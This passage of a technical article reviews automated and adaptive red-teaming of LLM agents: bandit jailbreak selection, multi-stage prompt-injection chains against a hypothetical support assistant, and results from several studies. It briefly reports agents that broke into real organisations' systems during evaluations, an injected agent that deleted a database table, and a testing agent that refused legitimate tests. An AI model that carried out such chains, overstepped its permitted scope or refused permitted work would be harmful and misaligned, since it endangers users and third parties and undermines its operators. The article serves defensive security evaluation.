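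They ran 10,000 trials per method against each model, with the same attack model and judge throughout. The table gives the number of successes and, in brackets, how many different harmful requests those successes involved.

| Target | Random combination | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
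| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Learning helped, but how much depends on what the testers want. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 188 more requests. The subtle bandit had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but covered 457 more requests than random combination. The subtle setting is therefore better for a team that wants to know how many kinds of request get through. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the adaptive system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on all three models, but this is true only of the aggressive bandit.

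The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The bandit learned from the verdicts of Llama Guard 2, the same judge that produced the figures above. If that judge wrongly counts certain kinds of reply as successful attacks, the bandit will learn to favor attacks that elicit them, whereas random combination will elicit them only by chance. The researchers also tuned their settings on Mistral-7B, one of the three targets.

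A further experiment separates learning during the test from learning beforehand. Zymet and colleagues trained bandits against one model, then used them on another for 5,000 trials without further training. The aggressive bandit trained on Llama-3-70B succeeded in 55.5% of trials on Mistral-7B. The bandit that learned on Mistral-7B itself did only slightly better, at 56.7%, though that figure includes early trials, when it had learned little. The bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama-3-70B, compared with 45.0% for learning on Llama-3-70B directly and 8.8% for random combination. Training on another model can therefore provide nearly all of the benefit of learning on the target model, or less than half of it.

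On HarmBench, the aggressive bandit succeeded on all 400 behaviours with Mistral-7B and on 93.4% with Llama-3-70B, where the best earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, had scored 67.2%. But the bandit had already learned from 10,000 trials against the same target, and it had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour. The comparison took the other methods' scores from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper and did not include random combination. On other requests and with another judge, random combination had succeeded in 8.8% of its trials against Llama-3-70B. At a quarter of that rate, 150 independent attempts would produce at least one success 96% of the time, so the number of attempts alone might explain much of the bandit's score.

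The bandit did not learn during the HarmBench test either. It chose tactics using what it had learned earlier, and the replies determined only when to stop. Under the definition above, the method's best-known result comes from design-time adaptation.

A bandit is also useful only when there are far more combinations than the budget can cover. The small battery for the support assistant had 24 combinations of template, goal and transformation, so the testers could run them all. One of the 10,000-trial simulations took 70 to 120 GPU hours.

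### More machinery does not always help

Zymet and colleagues tried enlarging their system in several ways. Considering 1,000 or 1,500 combinations per trial worked no better than 500, a second hidden layer in the network didn't help, and describing each text with 50 numbers instead of ten slowed learning.

Other components also affect the success rate. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an automated research loop that looks for weaknesses in AI agents. Against Claude Code running on three models, the loop succeeded 77% of the time on average. The rate fell to 59% without the component that checks whether a suspected weakness explains a success. It fell only to 74% without the memory component, although that version could still read the log of past attempts.

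Tools can even make an attack less successful. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three adaptive attacks against a small Llama model on 200 HarmBench behaviours, first in plain conversation and then with simulated tools. The tools belonged to the target's environment, so the experiment shows the effect of turning a chatbot into an agent, not of giving the attacker better tools.

| Attack | Success without tools | Success with tools | Behaviours gained | Behaviours lost |
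|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |

Dou and Yang call the effect non-monotonic because tools hurt two attacks and helped one. The two declines are too large to be due to chance, but the rise could be. If tools made no difference to ActorAttack, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 32 would occur about 30% of the time. The three attacks also used partly different success criteria, so the rows don't show which attack is best.

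Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, while ActorAttack does most of its planning at the start. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. A conversational attack that works very well against the support assistant's model alone may therefore do worse once the model can search documents and send emails.

Rollback was the component that did seem to help. It deletes a failed exchange from the conversation so that the target's refusal is no longer in its context. Dou and Yang's version of X-Teaming succeeded on 47 behaviours that the original missed, using rollback in 36 of them, while the original succeeded on 25 that their version missed. A customer can't delete messages from the support assistant's history, but can open a new ticket and resend only the messages that worked. That should have a similar effect,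 unless the assistant has access to earlier tickets.

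## How a multi-phase attack chain chooses its next stage

An attack that only rewords a refused request needs little more than the last reply. An attack chain also needs a record of what it has obtained and a rule for choosing what to try next. Some multi-phase attacks have no such rule. For example, *PI-Hunter* (2026), a study of prompt injection in AI agents, describes a comparison attacker that always runs the same three phases in the same order. It scans the agent's tools, holds a free, adaptive conversation with the agent, and passes the transcript to another model that extracts the results.

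### The routing loop

The software first identifies where an outsider's text can enter the application, which tools read that text, and which tools could do damage with it. It then repeats the loop below until it reaches the goal, runs out of attempts or has nothing left to try.

```
record = map_application()
while attempts_left > 0:
    ready = [s for s in stages
             if s.needs <= confirmed(record)    # preconditions met
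             and in_scope(s)                    # testers permit it
             and s.tries_left > 0]
    if not ready: stop("no stage available")
    stage   = router.pick(ready, record)        # rank, take the top one
    trace   = attempt(stage, record)            # uses up one attempt
    verdict = confirm(stage, trace)
    record.add(finding(stage, trace, verdict))
    if stage.is_goal and verdict == "confirmed": stop("goal reached")
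stop("budget spent")
```

A stage's preconditions, called `needs` in the code, are the findings it requires. The router ranks only the stages whose preconditions the software has already confirmed.

Many findings in this record are intermediate. For instance, learning the exact name of the support assistant's email tool breaks no security rule, but a later stage may need that name. Each finding must therefore include enough information for the software to use it safely and for a person to check it.

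| Field | In the support-assistant test | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant has an email tool with this exact name | Later stages can't use the finding |
| Evidence | The tool call in the trace | Nobody can check the claim |
| Origin | The ticket, the attempt number and the assistant's configuration | Nobody can repeat the attempt |
| Dependencies | The earlier findings that this one relied on | One false finding leaves others standing |
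| Status | Suspected, confirmed, blocked or expired | A guess can open the next stage |
| Lifetime | Until the conversation closes | The software uses something that no longer exists |
| Owner | The company's test mail server | The next stage may touch someone else's system |

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) describes a Google system that keeps such a record as a graph. Each path runs from a place where an attacker can plant text, such as a calendar, through the tool that reads it and the model's planning, to an action or a lasting change. Each link is marked untested, supported, blocked, conditional or saturated. In one illustration, the agent read a planted calendar entry in all four tests and went on to the email tool in two. A confirmation check blocked another route, and the route into the agent's memory was still untested.

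ASPIRE has one component that proposes tests of new routes and another that proposes tests to follow up promising ones. Each proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so a run has at most 128. A test succeeds only if fixed checks show that the harmful event happened and the trace links it to the planted text. When a test fails, a model identifies whether it stalled at retrieval, planning, the tool call or the final effect, and ASPIRE updates the graph accordingly.

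The record seems to matter a great deal. With a Gemini model running both the attack and the target, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests in the AgentDojo workplaces, and in none when He and colleagues removed the graph. The drop to zero is hard to attribute to the record alone, because the graph also shows which paths exist. Replacing the two specialised components with one general model, while keeping the graph, reduced the rate to 34.7%. ASPIRE carries forward mainly knowledge about the target, rather than access to it. Each test is a separate injection with its own harmless user request, so ASPIRE makes its routing decisions between tests and only partly builds a chain.

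A router also needs information about why a stage failed. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that browse the web for a user. Its software first watches the agent do an ordinary task, then ranks parts of the pages the agent visited, such as comments and titles, by how visible each is to the agent, whether an ordinary user can edit it, and how much text it holds. When an attack fails, the agent may have seen the planted text and ignored it, or the text may not have reached the agent intact. These failures look the same from outside, so a judge model checks whether the text reached the agent. If the agent ignored the text, the software rewrites it. If the text never arrived or was cut short, the software moves to the next part of the page.

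Syros and colleagues also recorded how far each attack got. They ran 11 combinations of user task and attacker's goal five times each against an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs but completed it in only 18. It adopted one goal, which required filling in a long form, four times but never completed it. The overall success rate of 33% doesn't show that most of the failures came after the agent had adopted the attacker's goal.

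### A three-stage chain against the support assistant

Suppose the testers want to extract the canary record from the support assistant in three stages, with the invented success rates below. The last stage includes returning the assistant's six-digit confirmation code.

| Stage | What it needs | What confirms it | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which tools exist | A customer account | The names match the developers' own list | 0.5 |
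| Influence a retrieved document | The name of the search tool and what it searches | The trace shows the testers' text in a search result | 0.4 |
| Get the canary sent out | The influenced document and the email tool's name | The test mail server receives the account number | 0.5 |

One full pass works only if all three stages succeed in a row:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10.$$

Three independent full passes give the testers a better chance:

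$$1-(1-0.10)^3 \approx 0.27.$$

If the software instead tries each stage up to three times and keeps what it has gained, the chance is

$$(1-0.5^3)(1-0.6^3)(1-0.5^3) = 0.875 \times 0.784 \times 0.875 \approx 0.60.$$

Both plans allow at most nine stage attempts. They also use about the same number on average, 4.6 for the three passes and 4.7 for the three tries per stage, because a pass ends as soon as one stage fails. If the software can use all nine attempts on whichever stages need them, both chances rise.

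| Attempt rule | Start again after a failure | Keep progress |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes, or three tries per stage | 27% | 60% |
| Nine stage attempts in total | 39% | 87% |

The improvement comes entirely from keeping progress, because only one stage is available at a time and the router has nothing to choose. A fixed script that sent each stage's input three times could get the same 60% if the assistant kept the progress and no input depended on an earlier reply. In this chain, however, the last stage needs the confirmation code from an earlier reply.

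The calculation assumes that tries at the same stage are independent. Suppose instead that 40% of such assistants always retrieve documents that a customer can influence, and the rest never do. Repeating the document stage is then useless. The chance of success falls to 31% with three tries per stage and 23% with three full passes, so most of the advantage disappears. A router can waste fewer attempts by trying a different route after a few failures.

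It also assumes that progress carries over between attempts. If the influenced document disappears whenever the email stage fails, the software has to influence a new one each time, and the chance of success within nine attempts falls from 87% to 65%. If every failure erases all progress, as it would when the test environment resets after each attempt, the chance is back to 39%.

The software must also detect its successes. If it detects only half of them at the document stage, the success rate there is effectively 0.2, and a chain with three tries per stage succeeds 37% of the time instead of 60%. If it accepts a stage that failed, it uses its remaining attempts on a chain that can't work.

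### Fixed rules, planning models and learned policies

Most applications have more than one possible attack path, so the router has to choose between them. For example, a customer might influence the support assistant's documents through a ticket attachment or the notes in a customer profile.

A router with fixed rules ranks the available stages by a formula that the testers wrote beforehand. A simple formula for estimating a stage's success rate after $s$ successes in $n$ tries is

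$$\hat{p} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

If the attachment route has failed twice, it scores 1/4. The untried profile route scores 1/2, so the software tries it next. Anyone with the record can recalculate that choice. However, somebody has to write every stage in advance, so if the assistant turns out to have a calendar tool that no stage mentions, the software won't test it.

A planning language model reads the record and proposes the next action, including actions the testers didn't foresee. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses such a planner to find and exploit weaknesses in software code. The planner keeps a list of steps, each with a goal, an action and a status of planned, done or blocked. After every action, it updates that step and revises later steps whose assumptions the result disproved. A controlling component then decides whether to continue, report success or give up.

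How well a planner works depends heavily on the software around it. *Incalmo* (2025) compares two attack systems for conventional computer networks, both running Claude Sonnet 4. One succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks and the other in three. Performance also depends on the model. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, reports a success rate of 74% when GPT-4o ran the attacking agent and 58% when Llama 3.3 70B did. More than a third of the Llama model's tool calls failed because of incorrect formatting, while GPT-4o had no such failures. Counting these as failed attacks would make the target look safer than it is.

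A planner that reads the application's replies can itself be prompt-injected if a reply or a retrieved document contains instructions, possibly by accident. Fixed rules that use only confirmed fields don't have this problem.

A learned policy chooses stages using results from earlier runs. Let $r$ be the record, $b$ the number of attempts left, and $p_s$ the chance that stage $s$ succeeds. The best possible chance of reaching the goal is then

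$$V_b(r) = \max_s \left[\, p_s\, V_{b-1}(r+s) + (1-p_s)\, V_{b-1}(r) \,\right],$$

where $r+s$ is the record after stage $s$ succeeds. $V$ is 1 once the goal is reached and 0 if the attempts run out first. For the support assistant's chain, with nine attempts and an empty record, $V$ is the 87% in the table above. Testers rarely know the true $p_s$, so a learned router has to estimate these values from experience.

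Learned routers of this kind seem to be rare in tests of LLM applications. Zymet and colleagues built a bandit that learned which request and tactic to combine, but each combination was a complete attack. *ASPIRE*, by He and colleagues, names two systems, AutoInject and PISmith, that learn attack policies through reinforcement learning. Both are prompt injection methods, which doesn't by itself make them stage routers.

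ASPIRE learns by storing short written lessons after a run, such as when to abandon an exhausted route, and retrieving the relevant ones before later decisions. Averaged over four attacking models, these lessons raised the success rate by about seven percentage points on each of two benchmarks. A tester can read a lesson and delete it if it's wrong, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights.

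| Router | Easy to audit | Hard to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Anyone can recalculate each choice from the record | Whether the testers left out an important stage |
| Planning language model | The plan and the stated reasons are in plain language | Whether the stated reason really produced the choice, and whether the model would choose the same way again |
| Learned policy | The score of each available stage, and the results over many runs | Why one stage scored higher than another |

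For a company testing its own assistant, it is probably best to have code decide which stages are possible and permitted, and a language model rank those stages. The model may still rank them poorly, but it can't skip a precondition.

### What PentestEval measured at each stage

The most detailed measurements of these choices come from conventional penetration testing, in which testers break into ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set up 12 vulnerable web applications and divided an attack into six stages. Experts wrote reference answers for the five stages that normally need human judgement. Nine language models then attempted each of these stages, starting from the experts' answer to the previous one.

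| Stage | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Standard tools describe the target | Not scored |
| Weakness gathering | List the weaknesses the target may have | 0.29 |
| Weakness filtering | Remove those that don't apply | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | Rank what to exploit next | 0.25 |
| Exploit generation | Write an attack that has the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | Repair an attack that doesn't run | 0.60 |

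The stages have different measures, so a higher score doesn't always mean that a stage is easier. Attack decision-making corresponds to routing. Its score is

$$P_A = \rho_A \cdot J_A,$$

where $\rho_A$ is the correlation between the model's priorities and the experts', and $J_A$ is the overlap between their top choices. A model with a correlation of 0.8 that shares half of its top choices with the experts would score 0.4. The best model scored 0.34. Ranking weaknesses by their standard severity scores, with no language model at all, scored 0.245. The average planner was therefore no better than a crude fixed rule.

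Yang and colleagues found that the models tended to ignore preconditions. In one scenario, the attacker had to log in as an administrator before running code on the server, but GPT-4o rated each weakness separately and missed this order. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average score only from 0.25 to 0.31, although DeepSeek-R1 went from 0.32 to 0.55. Giving them the correct aim of each step raised the average to 0.50. These results support checking preconditions in code.

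The researchers also ran the stages together as a pipeline, using GPT-4o, and replaced its answers with the experts' answers one stage at a time. They ran each version 36 times, three times on each application.

| Stages with expert answers | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Weakness gathering | 50% |
| Gathering and filtering | 53% |
| Gathering, filtering and decision-making | 67% |

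An expert list of weaknesses added about seven successful runs, and expert decisions then added about five more. With so few runs, the difference between the two gains could easily be chance, but it suggests that a router is of little use when its list of options is poor.

Updating the list of weaknesses during the attack also matters. In another scenario, an early success made the server reveal source code that mentioned a hidden page, and the pipeline added the page to its list. PentestGPT, an earlier tool, reached the page only after trying several known vulnerabilities, and PentestAgent followed its predefined routine and never reached it. Nuclei, a scanner that uses fixed templates, succeeded in 11% of runs overall but in all three runs on one application whose weakness matched a template.

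These numbers don't carry over directly to LLM applications, because the targets are conventional web applications, and Yang and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover systems built around language models. The models are also old, so today's planners probably score higher. An attack on a software bug tends to work every time on the same version, whereas the same ticket might fool the support assistant once and then fail. A failed attempt therefore gives a router less information about an LLM application than about an ordinary server.

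### The Dreadnode study

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers of the security firm Dreadnode, describes an agent that does much of the work of running a test. A person describes the objective in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 transformations, writes the test script, runs it and reports the results.

In the paper's case study, the agent tested Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. It used three kinds of attack, each with the original wording or one of four transformations. In about three hours, and without anyone writing code for the test, it ran 674 attacks comprising 7,727 trials. The paper reports a success rate of 85%.

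The 85% probably overstates how often the model complied. The paper doesn't define the figure, but it equals the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks. The paper lists only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, and the other 253 as refusals. Removing the 152 low-severity findings leaves 421, the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the 85% appears to count 152 refusals as successes. Without them the rate is 62%. Even that rate may be unreliable, because the same model, Kimi K2 according to the paper, wrote the attacks and judged them, and it may miss the same things in both roles.

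The three hours cover a small part of what the tool can do, and Dheekonda and colleagues expect a full assessment to take days. They didn't compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said skilled people are still better at tasks that include finding new chains of exploits.

He also said that the agent in charge sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model considers the objective harmful, a problem the paper doesn't list among its limitations. According to Help Net Security, these refusals are why the study used a Kimi model as attacker and judge. They are most likely in sensitive categories such as self-harm, where a company may most need the test. A report should therefore separate the tests the agent refused to run from the attacks the target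 resisted, so that readers don't assume an untested category has no weaknesses.

Few of the agent's choices in this study count as stage routing. Using a gradual conversation instead of an encoded request is a choice of technique, and neither technique needs anything the other obtained. The target was a model, and the study describes no tools or documents, so the agent had no separate parts of an application to move through. The attacks were still adaptive, since each revised its prompts based on the model's replies.

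The tool does something closer to routing when it applies a fixed rule that recommends gradual, multi-turn attacks for models that have resisted single messages. In the paper's examples of follow-up tests, however, a person reads the results and tells the agent what to try next. The study is good evidence that an agent can assemble and run hundreds of attacks quickly, but it provides almost no evidence on whether an agent can guide a chain through an application such as the support assistant.

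### Keeping an attacking agent within scope

An adaptive tester can act outside its permitted scope in ways that a script can't. A reviewer can check every address in the small scripted battery's 120 tickets beforehand. An attacking agent acts on what it finds, which may include a supplier's web address or a real customer's email. A router that ranks stages only by their chance of success would include these as possible targets.

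In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations. Those agents were themselves being evaluated, but an agent used to test an LLM application poses the same risk if it has similar skills and an open network connection.

The application under test can leave the permitted scope even if the tester's own software never does. In one of Syros and colleagues' attacks, text in a simulated online marketplace sent the browsing agent to a separate simulated database application, where it deleted a table. If the support assistant had access to a partner's booking system, a ticket could cause similar damage there, even though the partner never agreed to the test.

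The company should first isolate the test by running a copy of the assistant with invented records, test passwords and a mail server that delivers nothing to the outside world. Syros and colleagues use a closed network of web applications that they can reset to a known state. Co-RedTeam, the code-testing system from He and colleagues, runs its attacks in an isolated container. Resetting matters because some attacks leave lasting access behind. In one ASPIRE test, the target agent registered an attacker's key that gave access to every private repository. The key would have become a real weakness if the testers hadn't cleaned up.

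Isolation is rarely complete, since the assistant may need to reach its model provider. For the remaining connections, an allow-list names the addresses, accounts and tools that the test may use and blocks everything else. The block should be enforced in the network and in the code that runs tool calls, where no prompt can change it, and it has to apply to both the assistant's tools and the tester's. Co-RedTeam uses a separate model to check each action before it runs, which helps catch malformed or unsafe commands. But a checking model can make the same mistakes as the planner, so it can't replace the block.

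Stop rules limit the damage when something goes wrong. The software should halt if an action targets an unlisted address, if real personal data appears in a reply, or if it runs out of attempts. It should also stop when the canary leaks, because going further would add risk without strengthening the finding. Stages that delete data or change permissions should wait for a person's approval. An attempt to leave the permitted scope should end the whole run, even if the firewall blocked it, because the record that led the router there may contain other findings that lead out of scope. The testers can then correct the record before they continue.

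## Whether adaptive tests find more at the same cost

An adaptive test costs more than a list of fixed inputs, because the testers also pay for an attack model, for judging during the run and, in a chain, for a router. The usual argument for paying has four premises:

1. Real attackers adapt to their target.
2. Fixed tests therefore understate what those attackers can achieve.
3. Adapting during the test closes the gap.
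4. The gain is larger than the extra attempts alone would bring.

There is good evidence that attackers adapt and that fixed tests understate what they can do. Automated adaptation closes that gap on some targets but barely narrows it on others. Very few experiments have tested whether adaptation helps more than extra attempts would, which is the question that matters most to a company with a limited budget.

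### How people attack a live target

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In each scenario, contestants got a conversation between a user and an agent and could insert text in one place, such as the body of an email. They knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take, and in most scenarios they also had to make it hide the action from the user in its reply.

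Contestants could try an attack, watch what the agent did and revise the text before asking for a verdict. They made 271,588 attempts and requested a verdict on 67,634, about one in four, so they evidently revised a lot. Though the contestants were competing for prizes, a patient criminal would have the same reasons to revise.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants successfully attacked every model at least once.

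The rate per goal looks much worse for Opus 4.5, which failed in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. That took about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, contestants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios:

$$1-(1-0.005)^{324} \approx 0.80.$$

The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios. The others may have been harder, or contestants may have spent less time on them. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people probably strongly influenced the results.

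The competition doesn't show how much revising helped. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, whereas steady learning would have raised the success rate. The rate did rise for some models, possibly when someone found a technique that worked widely. But contestants moved freely between models and scenarios, so the totals can't show whether any one person was improving.

### What fixed tests miss

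In an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to directly measure the gap between adaptive and scripted attacks. The target agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, so a company that reran its old tests would have seen only an improvement.

Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it. They used a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace and held out the rest. Held-out tasks matter because an attack can overfit to the tasks used to develop it. On the held-out tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, which the red teamers hadn't used to develop them.

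This is strong evidence that a fixed test can understate the risk, but it is little evidence about adapting during a test, because people adapted the attack beforehand and the test sent it unchanged. A scripted scanner with that attack on its list would have scored the same 81%, so a company could reasonably conclude that it should update its scripts more often. CAISI doesn't say how many hours or queries the new attacks took, so the effort behind the improvement is unknown.

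Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for the 12 defences they attacked with their propose-and-score loop. Most of the papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add text to the prompt, and the reported rate for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was 2%. The table gives the results of the team's best automated attacks.

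| Kind of defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 96% against Meta SecAlign, 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
| A separate filter | Above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% against MELON, every case against Data Sentinel |

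The team checked all the attacks by hand in case any had exploited the scoring instead of the defence. While attacking StruQ, for example, their attack model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The automatic scoring also sometimes failed in their human competition, so human judges ruled on appeals.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original evaluation and chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against it. The 98% against RPO is for harmful requests in a chat, for example, while the 96% against Meta SecAlign is for simulated office tasks. They also deliberately put no limit on the attacker's computing power. That makes sense for testing whether anyone can break a defence, but it means the table can't show what adaptation adds at a given cost.

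### How far automated adaptation gets

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. There were more than 500 contestants, who could try more ideas than one program could, and the two sides didn't have equal budgets. Even so, a company whose adaptive scanner finds nothing can't assume that people would also fail.

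The team did see signs that feedback helped. Against Data Sentinel, the attack model started with simple prompts that failed immediately. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them.

Adaptation achieved much less against a more robust model. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. AgentDojo's fixed attack, tried once in each scenario, succeeded in four. Two attackers from earlier papers succeeded in five each, and the paper's own method, AutoPI, succeeded in six.

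AutoPI begins with the fixed attack, so the six scenarios it broke presumably include the four that the fixed attack broke. It was allowed up to 529 attempts on each of the 91 scenarios it failed to break, or about 48,000 in total. The attack model was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and a stronger one might have done better. But a company testing an assistant built on Haiku 5.5 would have learned little more from this adaptive attack than from a single fixed one.

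AI developers now report adaptive tests of their own models. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning, in a system card, that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". They also cite a Google report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. The model withstood the attacker in only 36% of scenarios when Google restricted it to one technique that involves faking a turn of the conversation.

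The attacker with fewer options succeeded in 64% of scenarios, compared with 40% for the one with more options. The attacker with more options presumably spent many of its attempts on techniques that didn't work. A router for the support assistant could have the same problem, because each added stage gives it another way to succeed but can also use up its attempts.

### Why fixed attacks are still worth keeping

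After the 13-model competition, Dziemian and colleagues sent 2,679 of the successful attacks unchanged to all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open model, and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Both rates are much higher than for an ordinary attempt, as expected for a set containing only attacks that had worked before.

An attack's success on other models depended most on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants could reuse a successful attack on other models during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

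A company can therefore get a lot from a short fixed list if the list includes attacks that have beaten robust models. Replaying them takes few resources and can show that an assistant is vulnerable to a known attack. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed set of attacks from this competition in their own evaluations. A failed replay does not by itself show that a model is resistant, because many of the attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues sent them back to the model they had originally beaten. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row.

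Preparation can matter more than adapting to the target's replies. On two of the three targets in *RedDarwin* (2026), attack methods developed beforehand succeeded more often on their first query than any competing method did with its full budget.

### How much the extra attempts explain

An adaptive attack usually gets many attempts, and the fixed attack in the comparison often gets one. Repetition alone can produce a large difference. If a fixed attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the number of attempts it needs to reach a success rate of $A$ follows from setting $1-(1-p)^K = A$:

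$$K = \frac{\ln(1-A)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

By this formula, an attack with an 11% chance of success per attempt would reach 81%, the success rate of CAISI's new attack, in 15 attempts. Both of CAISI's figures are for a single attempt, so the new attack was clearly better than the old one. The same figures would be misleading if the 81% had come from a search with 15 or more tries. For Meta SecAlign, an attack with a 2% chance would need 160 independent attempts to reach 96%, which isn't many for an automated search.

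Real attempts are rarely so independent. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times, the success rate rose from 57% to 80%. That would fit attacks that never succeed in a fifth of the cases and succeed 71% of the time in the rest. In that case, further repeats would find nothing new, and only a different attack could succeed in the remaining fifth.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by treating $p$ as unknown, with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The average success rate after $K$ attempts is then

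$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^K\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. A Beta distribution that matches CAISI's two averages predicts that another 25 repeats would raise the rate only from 80% to about 83%. If an adaptive attack given those 25 attempts reached 95%, extra attempts would be a poor explanation. Against a target where repetition was still finding new successes, the same 95% would be much less impressive.

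Chouldechova and colleagues show that simply repeating a request can succeed nearly as often as the best jailbreak. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier comparison had reported 88% for the best jailbreak, which also had about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. It had tried each unmodified request only once, and 31% succeeded.

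The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. The model is old, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The experiment shows that the original baseline was far too weak, but it doesn't prove that jailbreaks are useless. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of $K$ attempts first show that the new attack beats $K$ plain repeats.

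They also used an unusually high temperature, and a related experiment suggests why that helped. For most settings, raising the temperature left the average success rate of a single attempt at around 20% but increased the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. This can happen when successes are spread more evenly across requests. If one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and 49 attempts at each will succeed only on the first. If the rates are 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%, but 49 attempts will almost certainly succeed on the first and have a 92% chance of succeeding on the second.

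Varying the input at random can also help a great deal, depending on what varies. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), 100 queries that used a code-based variation raised the success rate against a defended Llama model from 4.7% to 67.0%. Another 100 queries that varied individual characters added only three percentage points. If an adaptive attack beats only the character version, its advantage may come from better wording that it could have produced without using the model's replies.

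### Experiments with equal budgets

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of feedback. Every method had the same 30 fixed jailbreak attacks and could try up to five on each harmful request, so the methods differed only in the order of attacks. One method used a fixed order based on how often each attack had worked on 50 other requests. Another started from the same success rates but updated them after each request, using a simple bandit. A third asked a language model to rank the attacks for each request, and a fourth combined that ranking with updating.

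The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, alone and behind a filter called Llama Guard. The last column is the average cost per request divided by the success rate, which is how *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a successful attack.

| Order of the attacks | Learns during the test | Success, no filter | Success behind the filter | Tokens per success behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | No | 77.0% | 19.0% | 70,100 |
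| Past success rates, updated | Yes | 77.6% | 25.4% | 45,500 |
| Language model's ranking | No | 79.0% | 28.0% | 114,500 |
| Language model's ranking, updated | Yes | 79.8% | 34.6% | 65,200 |

Without the filter, learning added less than one percentage point, because the old success rates still predicted well which attacks would work. With the filter, it added more than six points with either starting order, because the filter had changed which attacks worked. The attack with the best past record, for example, dropped out of the top ten. Learning can also lower the success rate. On Gemma-4-26B without a filter, the updated order succeeded on 87% of requests and the fixed one on 90%, probably because the bandit used some attempts on attacks it should have skipped.

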